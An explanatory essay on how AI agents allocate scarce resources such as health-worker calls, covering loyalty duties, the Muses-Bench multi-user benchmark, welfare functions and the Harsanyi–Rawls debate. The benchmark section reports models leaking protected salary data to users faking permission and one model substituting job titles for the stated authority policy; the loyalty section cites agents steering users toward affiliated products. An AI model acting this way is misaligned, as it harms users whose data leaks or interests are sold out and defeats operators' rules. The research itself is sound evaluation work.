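# How AI agents allocate limited resources among many users under aggregate objectives

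## One agent, many recipients and no duty to any one of them

Some AI agents decide who receives a scarce resource, such as a hospital bed, a medical monitor or a phone call from a health worker. The operator gives the agent a fixed amount to distribute among the population it serves and a total to maximize. How any one person fares matters only through its effect on that total.

The Indian non-profit ARMMAN sends preventive health information to pregnant women and new mothers by automated phone call. Because some of them drop out, it also employs health workers to make live calls. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* that 200,000 mothers are enrolled at any one time and that staff can make 1,000 live calls a week. Calling each mother once would take 200 weeks, or nearly four years. Since that is much longer than a pregnancy, many mothers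 will never get a live call, and ARMMAN uses software to help choose which mothers to call.

That software is the *allocator*, a general name for any agent, learned policy or language model that decides who receives a resource. (A policy, in this field, is a rule that maps the current situation to an action.) Each mother is a *recipient*. The 1,000 calls are the *budget*, written B in general and K when it counts the people whom a programme can serve in one period. A recipient's *utility* is a number for how much she gains from her share, which here might be the rise in her chance of staying with the programme. An *aggregate objective* is one quantity that depends on everybody's utilities, and the formula that combines them is the *welfare function*, W. With n recipients, and xᵢ for the share that goes to recipient i, the allocator's problem is:

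maximise W(u₁(x₁), …, uₙ(xₙ)) subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ B

For the weekly calls, n is 200,000, B is 1,000 and each xᵢ is either 0 or 1. The simplest W is a plain sum, and others give more weight to the people who are worst off.

The formula has no term for what the agent owes any individual recipient. Whether it owes them anything depends on whom it works for. It might work for a single user, or for several *principals*, people whose instructions or interests it must serve and who are each entitled to object when it ignores them. Or it might be responsible only for the total, as ARMMAN's allocator is.

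### An agent loyal to one user

Most of the 2026 proposals for single-user agents borrow from fiduciary law, which requires a physician or a lawyer to put the client's interests first. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) takes loyalty to mean avoiding self-dealing against the client's interests, and notes that conversational AI has no such duty today. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that developers owe their users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, whether or not a user is harmed.

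A more concrete scheme comes from Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*. Their worry is the travel agent that books an expensive hotel affiliated with its developer and never mentions the cheaper, better-reviewed ones. They would place four obligations on the companies that build and run agents:

- to disclose commercial ties that could sway the agent;
- to keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners when that materially undermines the user's interests;
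- to use data from the interaction only for carrying out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to more;
- to get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions, for instance in financial services.

The duty falls on companies because software has no legal personhood and no assets to pay a judgment. It applies only when the agent acts on authority a user has delegated to it, and only within the scope of that delegation.

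A bill in the US Senate is structured in much the same way. The June 2026 discussion draft, the Office of Senator Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf. The draft would bar such an agent from benefiting itself to the user's detriment, causing the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or departing from the user's directions or reasonable expectations. No contract, terms of service or form of consent could waive these duties, and the regulator would treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that the bill is now before the Senate Commerce Committee and points out that it leaves open who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

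Loyal Agents' *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026), a framework for testing agents against legal duties, includes a survey of the consumer terms for leading models. No company in the survey expressly accepts a duty of loyalty in those terms. Wang's *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines loyalty as control of information. The agent should not leak facts that the other side can exploit, and should not take in the other side's manipulative claims. On a benchmark of 10,298 samples, models fell measurably short on both counts, regardless of their general ability. Training against a language-model opponent cut leakage per response by 31 to 44 percentage points in single-turn exchanges for models with 8 billion parameters.

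ARMMAN's allocator falls outside all these proposals. No mother has delegated authority to it. The proposals mostly guard against a company profiting at its user's expense, but an allocator can pass over a mother without anyone profiting. Extending the duty to every recipient would not help much, because each week at least 199,000 of the 200,000 mothers would have a grievance, whichever 1,000 were chosen. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that fiduciaries can manage conflicting obligations, but their examples are healthcare and finance companies with duties to both clients and shareholders, whereas ARMMAN's conflict is among the mothers themselves.

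In their example, a lawyer who uses one client's information to benefit another breaches the duty of loyalty, even if the first client loses nothing. An allocator routinely does this when it compares one mother's information with another's to decide which of them the health worker calls.

### An agent with several principals

An assistant that a whole team shares is a different case again, since everyone on the team can give it instructions and expect it to act on them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, write its problem as a weighted sum with hard constraints:

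maximise over actions a: Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ) subject to a ∈ F(C_share, Π)

An action a might be a reply, a tool call or a decision to disclose something. Uᵢ is the utility of user i, given that user's private context Cᵢ and level of authority pᵢ. The weight wᵢ is zero or more and comes from outside the agent. F is the set of actions that an explicit policy Π permits, given the context that the users share (C_share). Under the policy, the agent may not satisfy a junior person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone senior, or reveal private information to anyone whom the policy does not authorise, however much doing so would add to the sum.

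Without F, this would be an ordinary aggregate objective, and a user with a small weight could lose everything to the other users. The constraints rule out some of those losses.

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark on this formula, Muses-Bench, which fixes the weights and constraints beforehand and then checks whether a language model respects them. It has three scenarios:

- **Instruction following.** A chief executive tells the assistant to halt development of a new model while an engineer asks it to carry on. The assistant has to work out whose instructions stand (304 cases) and, in a separate set of 1,298 cases, produce the work that they call for. Each case has two to ten users, and higher authority wins a conflict.
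- **Access control.** The assistant guards a restricted resource such as a salary database. It must give the contents to people on an authorised list and refuse everyone else, some of whom fake permission or apply pressure (216 cases).
- **Meeting coordination.** The assistant finds a time for a group (216 cases). Everyone's preferences weigh the same, but a time that a required attendee cannot make is no solution. In half the cases users hold back some of their constraints until the assistant asks.

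Across the 26 models the scores, out of 100, ran as follows.

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the right instructions | 14.8 (Llama 3 8B) | 97.3 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Carrying instructions out | 29.8 (Llama 3 8B) | 93.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Keeping data from unauthorised users | 77.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 100.0 (GPT-5.2) |
| Serving authorised users | 54.9 (GPT-5 Nano) | 97.5 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
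| Scheduling a valid meeting | 22.9 (Llama 3 70B) | 80.1 (GLM-5.3) |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had the best average at 90.5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 87.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 85.6. The averages don't show the trade-off some models made between serving authorised users and protecting secrets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served nearly every authorised user but leaked more than any other model. GPT-5.2 scored only 61.2 for serving authorised users, though it kept every secret.

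Conflict between users lowered accuracy for nearly every model. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 94.2% of the constraints in users' instructions when those instructions agreed and 86.8% when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 86% to 62%.

In their controls, Yang and colleagues reran the meeting cases on four models, replacing the participants with one organiser who answered from everybody's calendar. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 63.0% to 94.4% when all the availability was provided at the start. Since the calendars had not changed, most of the difficulty must have come from keeping track of several people at once. Success also fell, and conversations got longer, as the number of participants grew from 2 towards 20.

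In access control, the assistant treated users differently when others were present. GPT-5.2 served authorised users 99.5% of the time when they were alone with it, but 60.3% of the time when others, including attackers, were present. However, it leaked secrets in 32% of episodes when alone with an attacker and in none when others were there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, kept secrets better when alone with an attacker. One user's treatment can therefore depend on who else is talking, but it is hard to draw a more general rule because the four models disagree.

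Another control helps show whether models apply the priorities they are given or their own. Yang and colleagues gave the top authority level to the person with the most junior title and stated in the prompt that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models performed as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell by 6.7 points, which suggests that it relied partly on job titles. One way to address such failures is to enforce the rules outside the model. *Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but checks permissions and precedence in the code around the model.

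All these scores measure compliance with priorities that somebody has already set, as Yang and colleagues state explicitly. They leave to future work the problem of combining preferences when the weights vary between people or tasks. They call the fixed hierarchy a parameter of the benchmark and do not recommend it. In real deployments, they write, authority should come from explicit policy that others can audit, and users should be able to contest decisions. An operator can learn from Muses-Bench whether a model will apply a given set of weights, but not whether those weights are good.

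### An agent that answers only for a total

Muses-Bench counts it as a failure when the assistant turns away an authorised user, however well everyone else did. The ARMMAN objective has no comparable rule for individual mothers.

Suppose three mothers are waiting and the health worker has time for one call. Asha has a 90% chance of staying in the programme, and a call would raise it to 92%. A call would raise Bina's chance from 40% to 70%, and Chitra's from 10% to 15%. With no call, the programme can expect to keep 1.40 of the three. Calling Asha raises that to 1.42, calling Chitra to 1.45 and calling Bina to 1.70. An allocator that maximises the sum therefore picks Bina. Chitra gets nothing, although she is by far the most likely to drop out. Under its objective, the allocator has not failed her, and calling her would have been a mistake because it would have made the expected total 0.25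 lower.

Chitra might hope for a call next week, since she will be ahead of Asha if Bina has had her call and nothing else has changed. But in a population of 200,000, there may well be another mother who ranks above Chitra in any given week. Chitra still gets the automated calls and misses only the scarce resource. An allocator with a different welfare function, such as one that maximised the utility of the worst-off mother, would ring Chitra first.

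Xiong and colleagues study a version of the problem in which each mother can receive at most one live call. They mention fairness as one reason an organiser might want this limit, and it does spread the calls over more people. But the problem sets no minimum, so a policy can satisfy every constraint and still never call a certain kind of mother. They also observe that intervening does not always improve the outcome, so the best policy may leave part of the budget unused. Even when a call is left over, a mother has no claim to it unless calling her would raise the total.

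A mother who wants to know why nobody rang her has to complain to the operator, not the agent. The reasons that Genasci Smith and colleagues give for placing loyalty duties on companies apply here too, because an allocator has no legal personhood or assets either. The formula may have underestimated her utility, so that a call would have done her far more good than predicted. That is an error even under the allocator's own objective, and better data could correct it. Or the estimate may be right, and she may object to the programme adding people up in this way or to a limit of 1,000 calls a week. The welfare function and the budget are not set by the allocator, which can work perfectly even when both are indefensible, so only the operator or whoever funds it can answer for them.

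The law may give a recipient further protection, depending on where she lives and what the allocator is handing out. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe US state laws that impose obligations on automated systems that make or substantially contribute to decisions in listed fields such as employment, housing and insurance. The EU AI Act classes a system as high-risk based on its intended use. The protections include impact assessments and disclosure of the risk of algorithmic discrimination. These could expose an allocator that passes over a group for a bad reason, but neither entitles a particular person to a share.

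Legal coverage is also incomplete. Colorado enacted the first comprehensive state law on AI systems in 2024, but repealed and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The replacement narrows companies' obligations to transparency and limits consumers' rights over automated decisions. American and European rules are also unlikely to apply to a charity's phone calls in India. Where no statute applies, a recipient has only whatever appeal the operator chooses to offer.

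## Turning many people's gains into one number to maximise

An operator accountable for a welfare function must first choose one, and that choice can matter as much to a recipient as the size of the budget. Economists and engineers mostly use a handful of these functions, and one small problem shows how much they differ.

An allocator has 14 units of a divisible resource, such as hours of physiotherapy, to share among three patients. Dina's utility from x units is 3√x, Emil's is 2√x and Farah's is √x. Because of the square root, each extra unit does less good than the one before. Dina, for example, gains 3 from her first unit and about 1.2 from her second. We assume for now that all three utilities are on one scale, so a gain of 1 means as much for Farah as for Dina.

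### The utilitarian rule

The utilitarian rule maximises the plain sum:

W(u) = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

The allocator gives each small amount of the resource to whoever would gain most from it, and stops when the last amount would add the same utility for any user. The slope of c√x is c/(2√x), so at that point 3/√x for Dina equals 2/√x for Emil and 1/√x for Farah. The shares are therefore in the ratio 9 : 4 : 1. These numbers add up to 14, so Dina gets 9 units, Emil 4 and Farah 1. Their utilities are also 9, 4 and 1, which sum to 14.

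Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, give two reasons for treating the sum as the standard measure of efficiency. First, operators already use it when they maximise the number of surgeries an operating theatre completes or the years of life gained from donated organs. Second, if recipients could compensate one another in cash, the sum would be the only sensible measure, because a larger total could leave everybody better off. But patients on a waiting list usually can't pay each other, so Farah would get only what the allocation gives her.

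The rule's main weakness is that it counts only the total, so utilities of 14, 0 and 0 score the same as 9, 4 and 1. Farah got something in the example only because of the square roots. If the utilities were 3x, 2x and x, Dina would gain more from every unit than the other two would, so she would get all 14 and they would get nothing, for a sum of 42.

### Maximin and leximin

The maximin rule looks only at the worst-off recipient:

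W(u) = min(u₁, …, uₙ)

Here the allocator can keep raising the lowest utility until all three are equal. If t is that common level, Dina needs t²/9 units, Emil t²/4 and Farah t², which add up to 49t²/36. Setting this equal to 14 gives t = 3.21, with 1.14 units for Dina, 2.57 for Emil and 10.29 for Farah. The sum of utilities falls to 9.62.

The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) summarises his principle as allowing inequality only as far as it is needed to make the worst-off better off. But the rule sets no limit on how much everyone else can lose. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) describes the case of a recipient who could not gain much even with the whole budget. Farah is in this position, since all 14 units would bring her only to 3.74. To raise her from 1 to 3.21, the allocator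 lowers Dina from 9 to 3.21.

Maximin can also be wasteful. If Farah can use only one unit, her utility can never exceed 1. Maximin is then satisfied if she gets her unit, Dina gets a ninth of a unit, Emil gets a quarter, and the remaining 12.6 units go unused, because allocating them can't raise the lowest utility above 1. *Leximin* fixes this by maximising the lowest utility, then the second-lowest without lowering the first, and so on. With Farah capped at one unit, leximin gives Dina 4 units and Emil 9, so each has a utility of 6. Like maximin, though, it would still accept any loss to Dina and Emil for the slightest gain to Farah.

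### Nash welfare

Nash welfare multiplies the utilities instead of adding them, which comes to the same thing as adding their logarithms:

W(u) = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, or equivalently log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ

Taking logarithms makes equal percentage gains count equally, so doubling Farah's utility from 1 to 2 counts as much as doubling Dina's from 9 to 18. In the example, log(3√x) equals log 3 plus half of log x, and log 3 is the same however the units are divided. The multipliers 3, 2 and 1 therefore don't affect the split, and everyone gets 4.67 units. The utilities are 6.48, 4.32 and 2.16, with a sum of 12.96. Their product is 60.5, compared with 36 for the utilitarian split and 33 for the maximin one.

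This looks like a reasonable compromise. John Nash derived it in 1950 as the deal that two rational bargainers would reach, and later work showed that certain bargaining procedures converge on it. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) questions whether the bargaining argument shows that the Nash solution is fair in general. In any case, the people who receive an allocator's resources don't bargain with anyone.

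Kalai and Smorodinsky's rival bargaining solution gives everyone the same fraction of the most they could have had alone. In this example it also happens to produce the equal split, with each patient getting 58% of their maximum.

Nash welfare cannot rank allocations when somebody must get nothing, because a single zero makes the whole product zero. If a mother's utility is what she gains from a live call, the product is zero whichever 1,000 mothers ARMMAN calls. The operator can avoid this by defining utility as each mother's chance of staying in the programme, which is above zero even without a call. With the three mothers from the previous section, the product is then 0.037 if the health worker calls Asha, 0.054 if she calls Chitra and 0.063 if she calls Bina. Nash welfare therefore picks Bina, as the sum does. But this result depends on what the operator counts as zero utility, which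 is easy to overlook.

### The alpha-fair family

All three rules belong to one family, with a parameter α (alpha) that sets how strongly the allocator dislikes inequality:

W(u) = Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α) for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

W(u) = Σᵢ log uᵢ for α = 1

At α = 0 this is the sum, and at α = 1 it is Nash welfare. As α grows towards infinity, the allocation approaches maximin. For the three patients, the shares are proportional to c^(2(1−α)/(1+α)), where c is the multiplier 3, 2 or 1. The exponent falls from 2 for the sum to 0 for Nash welfare and −2 for maximin, so the patient who gains most from a unit goes from getting the most units to getting the fewest.

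| α | Units for Dina, Emil, Farah | Their utilities | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian) | 9, 4, 1 | 9, 4, 1 | 14 |
| ½ | 6.24, 4.76, 3.00 | 7.49, 4.36, 1.73 | 13.59 |
| 1 (Nash) | 4.67, 4.67, 4.67 | 6.48, 4.32, 2.16 | 12.96 |
| 2 | 3.19, 4.18, 6.63 | 5.36, 4.09, 2.58 | 12.02 |
| ∞ (maximin) | 1.14, 2.57, 10.29 | 3.21, 3.21, 3.21 | 9.62 |

*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* explains α through trade-offs between recipients. If recipient j is better off than recipient i, a small gain for i justifies a loss to j of up to (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α times that gain. Under the utilitarian split, Dina's utility is nine times Farah's, so at the margin an allocator with α = 1 would take up to 9 units of utility from Dina to give Farah 1. With α = 2, it would take up to 81.

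Few operators have a view on whether the right number is 9 or 81. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) reports this as the general criticism of the family: it is often not apparent in advance which α suits an application. Chen and Hooker describe an alternative, by Hooker and Williams, whose parameter Δ is in the same units as utility:

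W(u) = (n−1)Δ + Σᵢ max(uᵢ − Δ, u_min)

The rule treats anyone within Δ of the worst-off recipient as disadvantaged and scores them all as if they were at the bottom. It scores everyone else in the ordinary utilitarian way. Among the utilitarian, Nash and maximin splits, the utilitarian one scores highest when Δ is below about 2.2, and the maximin one scores highest above that. An operator can probably explain "we give priority to anyone within two points of the lowest" more easily than "α is 1.5". The drawback is that the rule ignores changes among people inside the band unless they affect the very lowest.

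### The generalised Gini function

The generalised Gini function takes another route between the sum and maximin. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest:

W(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, where u₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎ and w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

If all the weight is on the lowest utility, the function becomes maximin, as *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If the weights are equal, it ranks allocations as the sum does. The economist John Weymark worked out the function's properties in 1981 for the study of income inequality. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) recommends it for its simplicity, generality and well-understood properties.

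With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the three splits score as follows:

- utilitarian: ½ × 1 + ⅓ × 4 + ⅙ × 9 = 3.33
- Nash: ½ × 2.16 + ⅓ × 4.32 + ⅙ × 6.48 = 3.60
- maximin: 3.21, since all three utilities are the same

The Nash split scores highest of these, but the best available split gives Dina 3.71 units, Emil 6.59 and Farah 3.71, for a score of 3.64. Farah's utility is then 1.93, less than the 2.16 she gets from an equal split, even though the function puts its largest weight on her. This happens because Emil gets twice as much from a unit as she does while his weight is two-thirds of hers, so his higher gain outweighs his lower weight. With linear utilities, Farah gets nothing, while Dina gets 5.6 units and Emil gets 8.4. An operator who wants to protect people like Farah has to make the weights fall more steeply than recipients' gains per unit rise.

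Sorting also means that the utility of someone unaffected by a choice can change which option scores higher. Suppose the allocator must choose between utilities of 8 and 8 for Dina and Emil, or 4 and 15, and neither option affects Farah. With the same weights, 8 and 8 scores higher if Farah's utility is 0 (4.00 against 3.83), but 4 and 15 scores higher if hers is 20 (10.33 against 10.00). This never happens with the sum or the alpha-fair functions, because each person contributes a separate term.

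### Measuring inequality is a different job

The Gini coefficient shares a name with this function but does something else. It measures how unequal a set of numbers is, by averaging the gaps between every pair and dividing by twice the mean, ū:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |uᵢ − uⱼ| / (2n²ū)

The Gini coefficient of the patients' utilities is 0.38 for the utilitarian split, 0.22 for the Nash split and 0 for the maximin split. The order changes when the coefficient is calculated from their units instead. The Nash split is then perfectly equal, at 0, and the maximin split is the most unequal of the three, at 0.44, because Farah needs so many more units than the others to reach the same utility. A report that an allocator has "a Gini of 0.2" therefore means little unless the reader knows what quantity was measured.

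It also makes a poor objective. Three utilities of 0.1 have the same coefficient as three of 3.21, so an allocator that only minimised G would not prefer the second. Making Dina better off at nobody's expense would usually raise G, which the allocator would treat as a worse result. A lower coefficient also doesn't mean that the worst-off recipient has gained. The best split under the generalised Gini weights above has a coefficient of 0.20, slightly lower than the Nash split's, but Farah is worse off than under the Nash split. Chen and Hooker class the coefficient as a pure fairness measure, suitable for cases where equity is the only concern.

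In practice, operators who use the Gini coefficient (G) combine it with a total. Chen and Hooker mention a food-bank model that weighs the coefficient against the amount of food delivered. Another natural combination, as *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes, is mean utility multiplied by 1 − G, which is a generalised Gini function. With three recipients, its weights are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

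### Four axioms that separate the rules

An example other than Dina and Farah's might favour a different rule, so economists compare welfare functions by their general properties, or axioms. Four axioms matter most here.

*Monotonicity* requires W to rise whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. *Anonymity* requires W to stay the same if two recipients swap utilities. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines *preference for equality*, also known as the Pigou–Dalton principle, as requiring W to rise whenever a better-off person gives up an amount of utility δ and a worse-off person gains the same δ, provided δ is smaller than the gap between their utilities. *Independence of scale* requires the allocator's choice to stay the same if one recipient's utilities are all multiplied by a positive constant.

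| Rule | Monotonicity | Anonymity | Preference for equality | Independence of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximin | Weakly | Yes | Weakly | No |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alpha-fair, other α above 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generalised Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 − Gini coefficient | No | Yes | Yes | No |

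"Weakly" means that W never moves in the wrong direction but may stay the same, which is how maximin threw away 12.6 units. The entries for Nash welfare and the alpha-fair functions assume that every utility is above zero. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a plain sum (the first row) satisfies efficiency and impartiality but generally fails equity.

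Preference for equality applies only when a transfer loses no utility, and real transfers nearly always lose some. Starting from the utilitarian split, moving one unit from Dina to Farah lowers Dina's utility by 0.51 and raises Farah's by 0.41. The axiom doesn't determine whether that transfer is worth making. Every function in the table that satisfies the axiom allows some loss, and α sets how much.

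Independence of scale matters more for an AI allocator than the other three, because the allocator's utilities come from somebody's data. If Dina's clinic scored patients out of 100 and the other clinics scored them out of 10, her utility would be multiplied by ten. The utilitarian rule would then give her 13.92 of the 14 units, while maximin would give her 0.01 because she would seem to be doing well already. Nash welfare would still give everyone 4.67. The same calibration error can therefore skew the utilitarian rule and maximin in opposite directions.

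There is an old dispute over whether different people's utilities can be put on one scale. Rawls doubted that they can. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that the same basic psychological laws govern everyone's preferences. In his view, comparing your utility with mine means asking how well off I would be with your circumstances, biology and life history. He conceded that such comparisons are often wrong, but said that we make them constantly, for instance when deciding which friend needs our time more.

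Which rule an allocator should use depends on what its numbers measure. ARMMAN's utilities are all chances of staying in one programme, so a bigger number means a bigger effect, and a rule that ignores differences of scale throws away useful information. When the numbers are people's own ratings of how much they want something, a high score may only mean that someone rates generously, so Nash welfare, which ignores differences of scale, is safer.

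### The price of fairness

Any rule other than the utilitarian one may give up some of the total. The *price of fairness* is the fraction lost:

price of fairness = (largest possible sum − sum under the fair rule) / largest possible sum

For the three patients the largest possible sum is 14 with square-root utilities and 42 with linear ones.

| Rule | Price, utilities 3√x, 2√x, √x | Price, utilities 3x, 2x, x |
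|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | 7.4% | 33.3% |
| Generalised Gini (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | 8.3% | 20.0% |
| Maximin | 31.3% | 45.5% |

Fairness reduces the total gain only slightly when returns diminish, because the units Dina loses did her little good. It reduces the total far more when her tenth unit is worth as much to her as her first.

Bertsimas and colleagues worked out how bad the price can get under alpha-fairness. Their main result assumes that each recipient could reach the same maximum utility if given everything, and that the set of achievable utilities is closed, bounded and convex (a mixture of two achievable outcomes is also achievable). The price is then at most

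1 − min over x from 1 to n of [x^(1+1/α) + n − x] / [x^(1+1/α) + (n − x)x]

With 100 recipients this comes to 81% for Nash welfare and 96% for maximin. The worst cases can arise in ordinary problems. Take two network links of capacity 1 and three data flows, two of which use one link each while the third needs both. The utilitarian rule gives the long flow nothing and gets a total of 2. Maximin gives each flow a half, for a total of 1.5, which is 25% less. The loss grows as links are added, because the long flow takes up capacity on all of them. With examples of this kind, Bertsimas and colleagues came within 0.023 of their bound in every case they tried. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) improves on earlier bounds and covers recipients whose maximum utilities differ, as Dina's, Emil's and Farah's do.

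These are worst cases, and an operator with data can compute the loss for its own population. Chen and Hooker did a small experiment of this kind on loans, using a public dataset of 1,000 people in Germany labelled as good or bad credit risks. They trained a model on 800 of them to predict repayment, then divided a fund of 5,000 among the other 200, whose requests were random amounts between 0 and 100. They repeated this with five random splits of the data. An applicant's utility was the size of the loan times the predicted chance of repaying it. In the data, 76% of older applicants were good risks, compared with 65% of those under 35. The utilitarian rule gave older applicants a larger share of what they had requested. Nash welfare narrowed this gap, even though the allocator did not have applicants' age groups, but it approved less lending relative to the requests. Utility is linear here,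 as in the harsher version of the 14-unit problem, so the utilitarian rule favours the applicants with the highest predicted chance of repayment.

The term "price of fairness" reflects a utilitarian view, since it measures what is lost from the sum. Bertsimas and colleagues also measure a *price of efficiency*, the fraction by which a rule's minimum falls short of the highest attainable minimum. The utilitarian split of the 14 units has a price of efficiency of 69%, because it leaves Farah at 1 when she could have had 3.21. The figure for the Nash split is 33%.

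### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

None of this settles which rule is right. The best-known argument for maximising the sum comes from Harsanyi. In his argument, you choose how to divide the 14 units without knowing whether you will be Dina, Emil or Farah, with a one-in-three chance of being each. On the standard theory, a rational person maximises expected utility, so you would choose the utilitarian split, where your expected utility is 4.67, over the Nash split (4.32) and maximin (3.21). In general, such a chooser picks whatever gives the highest average utility, which for a fixed population also gives the highest sum. Harsanyi holds that judging morally means choosing as though you were equally likely to be anyone.

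He had a second argument, from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, which does without the imaginary chooser. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises, all about ranking lotteries over outcomes:

1. The overall ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
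2. So does the ranking of what is better for each individual.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking must be a sum of individual utilities. This is striking because none of the premises involves addition. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that the sum can still count some people more than others. The equal weights come from the equal chances in Harsanyi's other argument.

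Critics have attacked the third premise. Suppose three people can choose between a certain utility of 3.21 each and a lottery that randomly gives one of them 9, another 4 and the third 1. Each expects 4.67 from the lottery and so prefers it, and the premise then requires society to prefer it too. Someone who values equality for its own sake has a reason to reject that conclusion, because the lottery is certain to leave one person with only 1.

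The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that the "utilities" in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure how well a person's life goes. They are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, numbers that describe how a person ranks gambles. If they don't measure well-being, Harsanyi has shown that we should add up something, but not that it should be well-being. Harsanyi thought that gambles do reveal what matters to people. By his reasoning, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must care at least a thousand times as much about the $1,000 as about the $5. Greaves defends him by arguing that nobody had a precise scale of well-being before decision theory, so there was no independent quantity for Harsanyi to get wrong, and the dispute is largely about words.

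ARMMAN's objective happens to avoid most of this problem. If staying counts as 1 and dropping out as 0, a mother's chance of staying is her expected utility, and adding up those chances follows the theorem. But this counts staying as equally important for every mother, though it surely matters more to a woman with a risky pregnancy than to one with a nurse next door.

### Rawls's objection and the replies

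Rawls used a similar thought experiment and reached a different conclusion. In his "original position", described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their personal characteristics and social circumstances. Rawls also assumes that they don't know their probability of ending up in each position. Without a figure such as one in three, they can't compute an average, and Rawls argues that they would judge each arrangement by its worst position.

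Harsanyi found this irrational. By the same rule, he wrote, you should turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one in New York if the Chicago job requires a flight, since the plane might crash. You could never cross a street either. Anyone who plans only for the worst case is still implicitly assigning it a probability, because they are behaving as if it were nearly certain.

Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, answered that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first do not depend on the second. If he is right, the example of the plane to Chicago does not count against maximin as a standard of fairness, but the veil of ignorance also gives that standard little support. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*,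 argues that people in the original position would reject Rawls's principle even if they had no probabilities to work with.

Harsanyi also attacked maximin as a standard of fairness. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says that maximin gives the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate, while common sense gives it to the patient it would do "much more good". The example is weaker than it looks, because it depends on asking who is worse off to begin with. If utility instead means the life a patient has left, the minimum is the same either way, since whoever misses out dies now, and leximin would then choose the otherwise healthy patient. Rawls also says that his principles are for choosing a society's institutions, which is a different problem from rationing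 a drug on a ward.

In another of his cases, which is harder to answer, a surplus can pay either for advanced mathematics lessons for someone with an exceptional gift, or for training that would bring a trivial improvement to a person with a severe intellectual disability. The disabled person is worse off under either option, so maximin requires the training, however small the benefit. Farah's 10.29 units are a mild example of the same problem.

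Rawls's deeper objection is to adding up different people's gains and losses at all. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* quotes him as saying that "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons." A person can sensibly put up with the dentist today to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. The utilitarian treats a whole society that way, even though one person bears the burden and another gets the benefit, so Farah is not compensated by Dina doing well.

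The philosopher R. M. Hare, quoted in the blog post *sacrifice and separate persons* (2005), replied that equal concern for people consists of giving equal weight to their interests, which the sum does. Harsanyi answered Rawls's related charge that putting one person's larger gain first treats the other as a mere means. He said this would be true of using someone's body or abilities for others' benefit without proper concern for her own interests, but not of declining to give her a resource she had no prior right to. He added that the charge would also apply to putting the smaller gain first, since refusing a person something vital to give another something trivial treats the first as a means too.

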